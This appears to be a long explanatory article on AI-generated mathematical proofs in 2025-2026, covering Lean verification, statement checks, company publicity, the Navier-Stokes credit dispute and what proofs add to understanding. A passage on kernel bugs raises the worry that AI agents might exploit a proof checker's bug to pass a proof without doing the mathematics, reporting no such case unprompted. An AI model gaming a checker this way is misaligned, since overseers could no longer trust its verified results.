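# AI in mathematics: publicity or concrete results, and how it compares with biology and materials research

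## What AI has done in mathematics, and what counts as an outcome

Large language models, the AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, began to settle open research problems in mathematics in 2025. In 2026 they settled several of the most famous ones. Some people regard these results as advertising for the companies that make the models. Others accept them as real mathematics but think they provide little understanding. Still others expect them to be useful in science and technology, as they hope AI will be in medicine and the search for new materials.

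The question became pressing quite suddenly. According to Plus Maths' *AI versus mathematics?*, an account of the summer of 2026, it was clear from around the middle of May that AI could solve some of the hardest problems in the subject. The main events, with the one that prepared the ground, are these:

- July 2025. Several AI models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students, which is a gold-medal score. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* treats this as the tipping point, although Olympiad problems have known answers.
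- May 2026. A model at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, found a counterexample to a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made in 1946, as Math Scholar's *Mathematicians address artificial intelligence* recounts. It concerned how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart.
- July 2026. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, the maker of Claude, used the model Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, an old claim about when a system of polynomial equations can be run backwards. The model was at work during the World Cup final, Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports, and several independent mathematicians have since verified the result.
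- 8 September 2026. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time. The problem carries a $1 million prize, and Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported both the solution and a controversy around it.
- 6 October 2026. OpenAI published 372 groups of AI-generated results at once (the October release). Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, described reactions running from excitement to frustration.
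- 20 November 2026. Alpöge, working with Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a statement from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. On the same day he and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result, which Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, thought would otherwise have been huge news.
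- 23 November 2026. Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem in computer science, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported on his blog. The question had been open since the late 1970s.

The pace of progress surprised people who were following it closely. In late May, Castelvecchi reported in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* (2026) that models could then write proofs of three or four pages at most, and a Google DeepMind researcher told him that a hundred pages was still beyond them. Six months later, the Riemann proof came to 17 million lines of code.

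### Conjectures, proofs and counterexamples

A conjecture is a precise statement that mathematicians believe or suspect to be true but have not yet proved. One example is the ternary Goldbach conjecture that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes (11, for instance, is 3 + 3 + 5). A computer can confirm this for many odd numbers, but infinitely many will remain untested. A proof covers all of them through a chain of steps that each follow from definitions and earlier results. A single counterexample, in this case an odd number greater than 5 that is not the sum of three primes, would have disproved the conjecture.

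Some counterexamples are easy to check. The one to the Jacobian conjecture is a set of explicit polynomials that anyone with a computer algebra program can test. Long proofs are harder to check. Harald Helfgott announced a proof of the ternary Goldbach conjecture in 2013, then found problems in it. By the time he believed he had fixed them, the proof was more than 500 pages long. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly dispatch on mathematics and AI, uses his case to explain why mathematicians want formal proofs, which break an argument into steps so basic that a computer can verify each one. Helfgott's proof passed such a check on 10 November 2026.

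### How Lean checks a proof

Formalizing a proof means rewriting it in a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Most mathematicians who do this use Lean. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) says he chose it mainly for Mathlib, a large library of mathematics that other people have already written and verified in Lean. Formalization used to be slow work that required experts. According to Quanta Magazine, a swarm of Anthropic's AI agents formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days in September 2026, producing about 13 million lines, and by November the company could do the same job in 30 hours.

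In Lean, the statement of a theorem and its proof are separate pieces of code. Someone writes the statement first, then a person or an AI model writes the proof, mostly in short commands that each stand for many small steps. Lean expands the commands until every step applies one of its logical rules to definitions, axioms or theorems already in place. Every proof must then pass the kernel, a small program that rejects it if any step does not follow, even if the argument sounds convincing in English.

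A bug in the kernel could let a false proof through, and discoveries of such bugs spiked briefly in 2026 because AI models had become very good at finding them. Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche* that users guard against this by exporting the finished proof and running it through several checkers written by different people, because a mistake in one is unlikely to recur in the others. Breitner also wrote a checker, `con-leche`, and formally proved that it cannot accept a false proof. He has seen no AI agent try to exploit a bug instead of doing the mathematics unless someone asked it to, though some people had worried that agents might.

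None of this machinery can tell whether the formal statement means what the original problem meant. A person has to read it and decide. This is the statement check, and Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, named it on the day of the Riemann release as work that experts still had to do. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, gives a small example of what can go wrong. With the letters changed, it looks like this:

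```
def Fermat : Prop :=
  ∀ x y z k : ℕ, k > 2 → x^k + y^k ≠ z^k
```

In words, the statement is that for all natural numbers x, y, z and k, if k is greater than 2, then xᵏ + yᵏ does not equal zᵏ. It resembles Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles proved in the 1990s, and Lean compiles it without an error. But it is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A correct version would require x and y to be greater than 0.

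That slip does little harm, because Lean would reject any attempt to prove a false statement. A slip that makes the statement too easy to prove is worse. If the author had typed `k < 0` instead of `k > 2`, the condition would never apply, because no natural number is less than 0. The statement would then be vacuously true, and Lean would accept a one-line proof that has nothing to do with Fermat's theorem, even though the file carries his name.

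Lean ignores names and comments, which are for human readers. For example, in sample code on Lean's home page, the comment above the definition of a prime describes a number with "no trivial divisors". The comment is wrong, because every prime has two trivial divisors, 1 and itself, but the code below it is correct.

For the Riemann hypothesis, the statement check was fairly easy because Mathlib already contained the statement, which fits on one line. It says that if the zeta function equals zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even number (−2, −4, −6 and so on), then the real part of s is ½. Even this line had needed some care. Mathematicians leave the zeta function undefined at 1, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib's version has an arbitrary value there. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* explains in a clause-by-clause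 reading that if this value had been 0, the statement would have been trivially false without the clause excluding 1.

*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published by the Lean and Mathlib communities one day after the proof, certified that experts in Lean and number theory had vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis and that dozens of people had compiled the code without errors. It also certified that two independent tools had confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's library was exactly the one in Mathlib, and that several checkers had accepted the exported proof. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) counted 175,187 modules and found that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms. One of the independent checkers checked the whole proof in under half an hour.

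Other statements are much harder to read. A formal version of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium Prize Problem, needed more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib just to state the conjecture, according to Xena. The start-up Axiom Math has formalized the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about the building blocks of symmetry whose original proof fills tens of thousands of pages. The theorem's formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and when Xena's post appeared, its author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the formal proof works, since a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false. This is decent evidence, but weaker than having a person read the lines.

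### How a medicine and a material get tested

A medicine starts with a target, usually a protein involved in a disease. Chemists look for a compound that acts on the target, improve it, test it in cells and animals, and settle on a drug candidate. Trials in people follow. In Phase 1, researchers give the candidate to a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers, mainly to find a safe dose. In Phase 2, they look for the first signs of an effect in up to a few hundred patients. In Phase 3, they randomly assign hundreds or thousands of patients to the candidate or to a comparison such as a placebo. This is the first stage that can show with much confidence whether patients do better on the candidate. A regulator, such as the Food and Drug Administration in the United States, then decides whether to approve it. A candidate can fail at any stage, and "a drug discovered by AI" can mean a compound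 at any of them, from one never tested in people to one in a large trial.

For a new material, a computer first calculates the energy of an imagined crystal from the arrangement of its atoms and compares it with the energies of competing compounds of the same elements. If no mixture of those compounds has a lower energy, the predicted material counts as stable. The next step is synthesis, which means finding the ingredients, temperatures and times that yield the compound, and the energy calculation is only of limited help here. Characterization, for example with X-rays, then establishes what the laboratory has made, which may be a mixture or an already known compound. Scale-up takes production from grams to tonnes at an acceptable cost and purity. Finally, in qualification, manufacturers test the material under the conditions of use: thousands of charging cycles for a battery, or long fatigue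 tests and certification for an aircraft part.

### Four levels of outcome

Comparing a theorem with a drug or a battery requires a common scale. Four levels are enough, and each has examples from long before current AI systems.

1. A checked result. In 2021 the mathematician Peter Scholze asked Lean users to validate a complicated new proof of his, and they confirmed it, as Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) relates.
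2. Use by other researchers. Number theorists took up the method that Wiles had developed for Fermat's Last Theorem, and by 2001 four of them had extended it to prove a much broader theorem about elliptic curves.
3. A working method or tool. Gradient descent finds the lowest point of a mathematical landscape by stepping downhill again and again, and engineers use it every day, for instance to train neural networks.
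4. A measured benefit to people outside research. In 2011 the US National Lung Screening Trial, with about 53,000 current and former heavy smokers, found 20 percent fewer deaths from lung cancer among those who had low-dose CT scans than among those who had chest X-rays.

A result may never move from one level to the next, and it may not move through them in order. In 1917, Johann Radon published the mathematics behind CT scanners, which rebuild an image of the body from many X-ray measurements, but Allan Cormack did not know of it and worked it out again decades later. A tool can also come into use before its proof. Yurii Nesterov devised a faster variant of gradient descent in 1983, and people used it for about four decades before Ernest Ryu proved in 2025, in long sessions with ChatGPT, that it always settles at a minimum rather than circling it forever. In Quanta Magazine's report, Ryu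 called this a good result but not a life-changing one.

The same scale applies to laboratory and clinical results. A successful Phase 3 trial reaches the fourth level. A predicted material that nobody has made has not yet reached the first level, because no one has synthesized and measured it to check the prediction.

Much of the disagreement over whether AI's mathematics is "concrete" comes from people having different levels in mind, and it can persist even when they agree on the facts. The Lean and Mathlib communities declared full confidence in the Riemann proof, which is a judgment at the first level, and added that they looked forward to work explaining its ideas. Jeremy Avigad of Carnegie Mellon University told Castelvecchi in May that the goal of mathematics is understanding, and that he did not want AI merely to report that a theorem is true. Understanding is hard to measure, but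 the second level is the nearest visible sign of it, since researchers seldom build on what they cannot follow. When OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, a first-level result, it spoke of helping scientists advance technology that benefits all of humanity, which is a hope about the third and fourth levels.

A well-publicized result can also be substantial. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois used a computer to prove that four colors are enough for any map, and the mathematics department advertised the theorem by stamping "Four colors suffice" on its outgoing mail. An AI company may likewise pick a problem because it is famous and time the announcement to suit itself. Those choices affect which problems get attention and what the public hears about them, but they do not affect whether the proof is valid.

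## The case that AI mathematics is mainly publicity

People who call AI mathematics publicity object to the companies' reasons for doing the work, their choice of problems and the way they release the answers. They also point to past announcements that claimed too much. Few of them say that the proofs are wrong. These objections don't depend on each other, and some have stronger evidence than others.

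### The commercial motive

In June 2026, 16 researchers published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), a statement of principles that grew out of a workshop in Leiden the previous September. More than 2,600 people have signed it, and the International Mathematical Union has endorsed it. Under the heading "Don't believe the hype", the researchers warned policymakers that technology companies have a strong commercial incentive to overstate what their products can do. They advised policymakers to consult experts, including mathematicians, rather than rely on press releases. They also objected to advertising that presents success at a particular mathematical task as evidence that a product can reason in general.

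Michael Harris of Columbia University, one of the 16, described the belief behind such advertising in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* (2026). He wrote that the industry has come to regard theoretical mathematics as an essential step toward artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do any intellectual work. Anyone who shares that belief will take a proof about prime numbers as a sign that the same product might also write software or draft contracts. A theorem with no commercial use can then help a company attract investors and customers, whether or not the belief is correct.

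OpenAI has openly linked its mathematical results to its products. In August 2026, as Gizmodo noticed, it announced its next major model, Astra, in the third paragraph of a blog post titled *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. The post also mentioned a program that gives 100,000 scientists and mathematicians free access to the company's best ChatGPT models. When OpenAI released its Navier–Stokes proof a month later, it wrote that its goal was "to report on the substantial progress of our AI models" and that it did not intend to claim the $1 million prize.

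The motive to exaggerate is real, and OpenAI more or less admits it. But that motive does not make a checked proof false. It matters most when outsiders have to take a company's word for something, and nobody has to take Anthropic's word for the Riemann hypothesis. The Leiden group wrote about the technology of May 2026, before most of the large formal proofs appeared. Even then it saw that formalization would leave one risk, a mismatch between the formal statement and the mathematics people have in mind.

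Even when a proof is correct, a company can overstate how new the ideas are or how little people contributed. It can also omit the problems that its model failed to solve and suggest uses that the theorem does not have.

### Famous problems as showcases

The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM), which mathematicians founded to defend their subject against AI, says the industry "has chosen mathematics to advertise the capabilities of their products". The *Open Letter about the Mathathon* makes a similar charge. It criticizes a Caltech event where participants would work on open problems using $2 million worth of AI credits from Anthropic and OpenAI, and describes an arms race among companies to be first to resolve prominent conjectures.

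Prominent problems are easier to publicize. A Millennium Prize Problem has a name and a cash prize, someone other than the company put it on the list, and the answer is yes or no. Metz's New York Times article, *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*, introduces all the prize problems to general readers in half a sentence. A method that let engineers simulate the air around a wing in half the time would probably be more useful to them, but much harder to put in a headline.

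The Navier–Stokes announcement shows how a famous result can be mistaken for a useful one. OpenAI correctly noted that engineers and scientists use the equations for aircraft design, weather forecasting and the study of blood flow. The theorem, however, concerns an idealized, infinitely divisible fluid, and shows that its speed can grow without limit in a finite time. Real fluids consist of molecules, so the result has no immediate practical consequences, as Quanta Magazine explained. OpenAI also said that a real fluid cannot move infinitely fast, but someone who reads the announcement quickly could easily conclude that the proof will improve aircraft.

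However, these problems were famous before AI companies took them up. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose the Millennium problems in 2000, and the Navier–Stokes question had already been open since the 1930s. A company that picks from this list is relying on mathematicians' own judgment of which problems matter.

The October release is also hard to explain as a hunt for headlines. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the release's apparent proofs cover 90 of the 500 open problems that AI models rate as the most important. Most of the 372 groups therefore fall outside that list, and few people beyond the relevant specialty will have heard of them. Results on famous problems seem to be announced separately rather than in bulk releases like this one.

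### Announcing first and explaining later

Mathematicians usually present a result in a paper, so specialists can examine the argument before the press hears of it. The Leiden group, which includes Bryna Kra of Northwestern University, objected to companies reversing that order by announcing results in press releases and blog posts, on "market timelines", often without the information experts need to evaluate them. The public then hears the company's view of a result before experts have formed their own.

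OpenAI's disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May was the group's main example. New Savanna (2026), a blog, quotes what two of the group's members told the New York Times. Rodrigo Ochigame of Leiden University complained that the company had put out "a flashy promotional video" and disclosed nothing about its prompts, training data or computing resources. Ursula Martin of Oxford thought that OpenAI had put a great deal of resources into Erdős's problems and got lucky with this one. She called that remarkable but said OpenAI had not told anyone about the failures.

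Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of AI companies, said much the same about the ten results of August in *Two critical updates re: Astra and mathematics*. An OpenAI researcher had acknowledged that the model failed on other problems, but the company did not say which, and Marcus called this "a numerator without a denominator". A system that succeeds ten times in 20 attempts is very different from one that succeeds ten times in 10,000. Alpöge had also quickly reproduced part of the work with Fable, a model that was already public, so Marcus wondered whether OpenAI's real advance was finding out which open problems can be solved by a certain kind of search. He did not think any of this diminished the accomplishment.

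In October OpenAI did disclose that the 372 groups of results came from attempts at about 4,000 problems. It disclosed less about its methods. Leech and colleagues found prompts for only ten of the proofs, along with compressed summaries of the model's attempts, which OpenAI called reasoning traces. For the rest, an outsider cannot easily tell how much humans steered the model. Human mathematicians seldom publish their failed attempts either, but they are not using their success rate to sell a product.

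The day after that release, AHM denied that the work advanced mathematics. "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done", the association wrote, and it called the publication of more than 700 files at once "a demonstration of power". In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) disagreed with the first complaint. He imagined the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy asking the self-taught Srinivasa Ramanujan who had requested his strange identities. He thinks anyone may solve an open problem, even a corporation that people hate, but he also wants mathematicians to press AI companies to behave better.

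The complaint about volume is stronger. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked for years toward a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimization problems even a slightly better approximate answer is hard to compute. The October release contained a proof. She found the paper "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help". Its citations were often irrelevant, and she had to ask Astra to assemble one basic claim from passages scattered through it. If many of the other papers are like this one, OpenAI has left mathematicians with an enormous amount of work.

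### The advisory group

By October OpenAI was taking advice on how to release its results. A week after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal had signed a declaration about a "severe misalignment" between the technology industry and their field (Howlett, *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*). OpenAI then approached several mathematicians about forming an external advisory board. With the company's agreement, they instead set up an independent group, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Its nine members, who include Timothy Gowers and Edward Witten, accept no payment and promise to publish their recommendations, but they have no power over what a company decides.

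Even in its post announcing this group, *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, OpenAI reported that its internal model had resolved more than 100 further problems.

In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* (2026), Martin Hairer, one of the nine, accused AI companies of releasing high-profile results with "abject levels of scholarship" and thought it naive to expect them not to spin the group's advice. He joined partly because OpenAI could have used a refusal for easy publicity, by portraying mathematicians as "out of touch luddites". Jérôme Buzzi was not persuaded, and commented on Hairer's post that companies could easily have hired academics to help them meet academic standards if they had been interested in the slightest.

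Accounts differ on whether OpenAI followed the advice. Aaronson wrote that OpenAI published the October results on the group's recommendation. AHM countered that the group had begun its advice by saying companies should not test advanced problems on internal models at all, and that OpenAI had ignored this. Both accounts can be right, since the group might have disliked the testing but still wanted the results published once they existed.

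The group's involvement is some evidence that the October release was not just a stunt, because a company planning a stunt has little reason to consult nine eminent people who are free to criticize it in public. The evidence is not very strong, because their names also make the company look more respectable.

OpenAI changed its behavior further in the weeks after the October release. It pledged $5 million to a mathematics foundation, and Euronews' headline, *After AI maths backlash, OpenAI pledges $5m to math foundation* (2026), linked the pledge to the criticism. For three new results on 26 October, it asked outside experts to act as "shepherds" and organize groups to understand each one. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* described the manuscripts as "a form of raw research data", a much more modest description than a press release usually gives.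 Some of this may also be public relations, but it answers part of the complaint.

### Announcements that claimed too much

Critics can also point to past exaggerated claims, including one from October 2025. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, runs a website that lists the problems Paul Erdős posed and marks each as open or solved. Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, posted on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on 11 others. Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". On his site, "open" meant only that he did not know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found published papers that he had missed. Weil deleted the post. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the episode embarrassing.

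Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher who had also publicized the finds, conceded that the model had only located existing solutions, but argued that this was hard and valuable. He had a point, since a solution can go unnoticed for decades in a paper that uses different terminology or treats the problem in passing, and a mathematician who does not know of it may spend months proving it again. The finds also let Bloom correct his list. GPT-5 had proved good at searching the literature, but that was not what OpenAI had advertised.

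When OpenAI announced the ten results of August 2026, it said that the problems had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade". Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reported that this was misleading for two of the most exciting results. One was a better estimate of how tightly balls can fill a space of 1,000 or more dimensions. Its proof depended on an argument from a 2016 paper by Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University and a collaborator but presented it as original, and Miller accused OpenAI of effectively plagiarizing him. The other was an example of a group, in the algebraic sense, that simpler groups cannot approximate in a particular way. The key step in that proof combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019.

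OpenAI changed the wording of its announcement, promised small updates to the paper and said it was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians. Francesco Fournier-Facio of the University of Cambridge thought the company's mathematicians had done their best in the paper itself to credit the group theory ideas. He blamed "the big PR machine" for trying to sound as impressive as possible. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, called the result "creative and at the same time elementary".

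The 2025 episode is the more damaging of the two, because GPT-5 had solved none of the ten problems. In 2026 there were new theorems, but OpenAI understated how much other people had done to prepare for them. Specialists caught the problem within days in both cases. This record is a good reason to wait for specialists before believing a company's claims about novelty or credit, but a much weaker reason to doubt a theorem that has passed a proof checker.

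### The Navier–Stokes race

The case that AI mathematics is mainly publicity is strongest in the dispute over Navier–Stokes, where competition to be first influenced almost everything except the logic of the proof.

Luis Martínez-Zoroa and his adviser, Diego Córdoba, worked without AI on how to make the equations of fluid flow break down. Martínez-Zoroa began to develop a pen-and-paper method in a 2021 dissertation, while most others in the area relied on computer simulations. The two built a solution from infinitely many layers, each well behaved on its own. By 2023 they had proved that the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction, can break down when an outside force acts on the fluid. But their force was too irregular for the Millennium problem, which requires a smooth one. Both of the AI-assisted teams that later got past this obstacle relied heavily on the pair's work,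 according to Quanta Magazine. Charles Fefferman of Princeton, who wrote the official description of the prize problem, called Martínez-Zoroa and Córdoba the heroes of the story.

Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge worked on these questions for most of a year, with Claude and with OpenAI's coding agent Codex. Progress was slow until a breakthrough on 15 August 2026. A week later they had a Lean-verified proof that the Euler equations can break down under a smooth force. Buckmaster called the first AI-written proof Alpöge sent him the most horrendous he had ever read. Scientific American reported that the two began working through it step by step to produce a proof that others could follow.

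OpenAI says it heard a rumor on 1 September that two Millennium problems had been solved. It had been training a new internal model for four days and decided to try it on every open Millennium problem and a few others. Nearly 100 agents, working together for about 50 hours, found a breakdown of the Euler equations with no outside force. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler result as a starting point. Some groups tried to prove that the fluid always stays smooth, while others tried to disprove it. OpenAI periodically used Codex to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them on. The successful group, which had about 10,000 agents running at once, reached a proof on 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to formalize and verify it in Lean.

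Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". The software developer Simon Willison calculated on his blog that the 300 billion output tokens for all the problems would have cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that rate, the 130 billion tokens for Navier–Stokes alone would have cost $6.5 million. The internal model may have cost more or less to run, but either way OpenAI spent more than the prize is worth and did not intend to claim it, which is hard to explain unless the company valued being first.

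OpenAI contacted Buckmaster and Alpöge on 6 September. What happened next is in dispute:

- *When OpenAI began.* Buckmaster asked when OpenAI had sent its first prompt. He says that he got no direct answer for some time, and then learned that it was within the past few days, after information about his work had reached the company. OpenAI's published account agrees that the effort followed the rumor.
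- *How it chose its approach.* Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI turned its attention to outside forces, an often neglected part of the problem, only after hearing about the pair's work. OpenAI says that it gave different groups of agents all four official versions of the problem.
- *Private drafts.* The pair had put all their drafts into Codex. Buckmaster says that OpenAI told him the model had not looked up user data, but did not answer when he asked again about training. OpenAI later wrote that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the work before it was public. It added that it could not rule out, though it thought it unlikely, that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped to improve its models.
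- *Credit.* OpenAI says that it offered a joint announcement recognizing the pair's priority. By Buckmaster's account, it offered to wait for him to publish or to let him write the paper on its result, but would not have Alpöge as a co-author because he worked for a competitor. Buckmaster also says that during the meeting he heard the question that became the headline of Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'*

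Just before midnight on 7 September, Buckmaster published his statement and three papers. He apologized for one of them, which he said "can only be described as AI slop". OpenAI announced its proof the next morning. The company acknowledged that the pair's result on the Euler equations with an outside force came first, and noted that its own Euler result was different and that the proofs differed significantly.

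Nobody outside OpenAI can settle the question about training data from these statements. But even if OpenAI saw none of the drafts, the pair's work helped the company. A rumor that someone has solved a problem suggests that it is within reach and worth spending millions on. Willison compared this to computer security, where word of an unpatched flaw can be enough to make someone send AI agents to find it. In his reading, OpenAI saw a chance to show off its newest model and did not think too hard about how it would look to scoop people who had been using its products.

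The race also had a downside for mathematics, because the pair had meant to spend longer on a more elegant write-up and instead published something that one of them was ashamed of. The benefit of OpenAI's speed is harder to estimate. In November Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result, so OpenAI may have brought the solution forward by only a few months. But its theorem about the Euler equations without an outside force was new, and Fefferman said he was thrilled to see the prize problem solved.

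### The day after the share offering

Anthropic first sold its shares to the public on 19 November 2026, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis the next day, and news coverage linked the two events almost at once. The Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026) carried a photograph of Anthropic's chief commercial officer and its finance chief.

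The dates show that Anthropic stood to gain from good news that week, but not that anyone chose the date for that reason. The announcement came too late to raise more money from the offering, because the company had already set the price and sold the shares, though it could still have supported the share price afterwards. Lawyers may also have preferred to keep a spectacular announcement until after the sale, since US securities law limits what a company may say to promote its shares beforehand. Or Alpöge may simply have finished that week. By the autumn AI companies were announcing mathematical results so often that one was likely to fall close to any big event at either company. Knowing when the proof first compiled, and when someone settled on 20 November, would help to decide between these explanations.

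### Publicity and value

A critic who calls a result worthless except as publicity has to show that it is false, already known, trivial, or of no use to anyone who studies it. Motives, press releases and release dates are irrelevant. The Erdős claim of October 2025 fails as new mathematics because the solutions were already in print.

Many mathematicians judge the AI companies' behavior separately from the mathematical results. *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), published on Proofs and Prompts, a blog for mathematicians, collected first responses to the October release. In it, Tim Santens wrote that much could be said about the companies' behavior, but he called the results almost unbelievable. He singled out a proof of the "quasi-Riemann hypothesis", a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had considered complete science fiction. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University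 told The New York Times, in *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026), that a human who had produced one of the October proofs would get "an instant Fields Medal".

For years, Roman Sauer had used a trick of his own, replacing one kind of geometric space with an object from another field. He had recently relied on it in a paper with Sabine Braun. He then found the trick in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that he said "could not be farther apart". He called the solutions deeply creative and said he was stunned. Moshkovitz was exasperated with the Unique Games paper, but she told Aaronson that there was "a lot for us to learn from the aliens".

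A critic can accept all this and still argue that AI mathematics is mainly publicity. OpenAI got the full attention for Navier–Stokes immediately, but any benefit to mathematicians from the October papers will come slowly, after people like Moshkovitz have made sense of them.

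## The case that solving famous problems is not the same as building theory

Moshkovitz had a complete proof of the Unique Games Conjecture and still had to work out why the conjecture was true. Many mathematicians who accept the AI results have the same complaint. They value a proof mainly for the concepts and methods it contributes, and they think AI has mostly delivered answers.

### Problem-solvers and theory-builders

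In his essay *The Two Cultures of Mathematics* (2000), Timothy Gowers, now a member of AGMAI, distinguished mathematicians who solve problems in order to understand mathematics better from those who want to understand mathematics so that they can solve more problems. Most people see some truth in both attitudes but lean toward one. In a passage reproduced in *Quotations Timothy Gowers*, he said that mathematics obviously needs both theory-builders and problem-solvers. He also warned that someone who spends years alone on a problem may find that nobody cares about it any more, unless it is very famous.

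Gowers wrote the essay partly to defend problem-solvers, because theory had more prestige. He thought the lasting ideas in his own field, combinatorics, were general principles, such as showing that an object exists by choosing one at random, and that people pick up these principles by reading each other's proofs. So even a committed problem-solver loses something if nobody can read the solution.

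In his 1994 essay *On proof and progress in mathematics*, the geometer William Thurston treated human understanding as the product of mathematics, and theorems and proofs as a means to it. One of his examples was the computer proof of the four color theorem. He thought the people who disliked the proof seldom doubted that it was right. In his view, they wanted to know why four colors are enough, and they could not learn that from a huge computation.

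Thurston had also seen that solving problems too fast can drive people out of a field. In the 1970s he proved a string of theorems about foliations, which are ways of slicing a space into layers, and within a few years most people had left the subject. Good questions remained, but outsiders found his papers hard to read, and newcomers thought there was little credit left to earn. When he moved on to three-dimensional spaces, he put much more effort into giving other people the tools and mental pictures they would need.

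Thurston had a personal stake in the argument, because Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had used his geometrization conjecture, about the possible shapes of three-dimensional spaces, as an example when they criticized speculative mathematics. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) notes that people who quote his essay often forget this, and that he never fully published his proof. In *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, Jaffe and Quinn called the essay extremely thoughtful but said it avoided their main concerns, which were "truth in advertising" and a complete proof in the written record.

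A proof in Lean gives Jaffe and Quinn nearly everything they asked for. It gives Thurston very little unless someone can explain it.

### What Fermat's Last Theorem left behind

Fermat's Last Theorem is the usual example of a conjecture that mattered less than the methods developed to prove it. The statement has few consequences. Carl Friedrich Gauss wrote in 1816 that it interested him little as an isolated proposition, because he could easily write many others like it that nobody could prove or refute.

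The proof connects it to something much larger:

1. Suppose that aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ for some positive whole numbers and a prime p of at least 5. In the 1980s Gerhard Frey used such a solution to write down an elliptic curve, y² = x(x − aᵖ)(x + bᵖ), which would have very strange properties.
2. An elliptic curve is modular if a single, highly symmetric function (a modular form) encodes how many solutions the curve has modulo each prime. In 1986 Ken Ribet proved that Frey's curve could not be modular.
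3. Yutaka Taniyama and Goro Shimura had suggested in the 1950s that every elliptic curve with rational coefficients is modular. If they were right, Frey's curve cannot exist, and neither can the solution to Fermat's equation.
4. Andrew Wiles, with help from Richard Taylor, proved enough of the Taniyama–Shimura conjecture to cover Frey's curve.

Wiles's main tool was modularity lifting. He first showed that a curve matches a modular form if one looks only at remainders after division by a small prime, and then lifted this partial match to a full one. Number theorists later extended the idea to all elliptic curves with rational coefficients. Michael Harris, one of the Leiden group, and others used later versions to prove the Sato–Tate conjecture, which describes how a curve's number of solutions varies from prime to prime.

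If number theorists had learned in 1993 only that Fermat's Last Theorem was true, they would have gained almost nothing they could use, not even a shortcut to a machine proof. When Claude formalized the theorem in August 2026, it had to use Wiles's methods. The timeline in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* includes a milestone for "Taylor–Wiles primes", the specially chosen primes on which the lifting argument depends.

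### What the Riemann hypothesis says, and what follows from it

The Riemann hypothesis is a harder test, because much follows from the statement alone. Primes become rarer as numbers get larger. There are 25 up to 100, and about 37.6 billion up to a trillion. A smooth formula, the logarithmic integral, predicts the second count to within about 38,000. The Riemann hypothesis is in effect the claim that this formula is never badly wrong.

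Each zero of the zeta function adds a wave to the difference between the true count and the formula. If a zero has real part r, its wave grows roughly like xʳ, where x is the number we have counted up to. The zeros that matter come in pairs symmetric around the line with real part ½, so they can't all lie to the left of it. At best, they all lie on the line, and every wave grows only about as fast as the square root of x.

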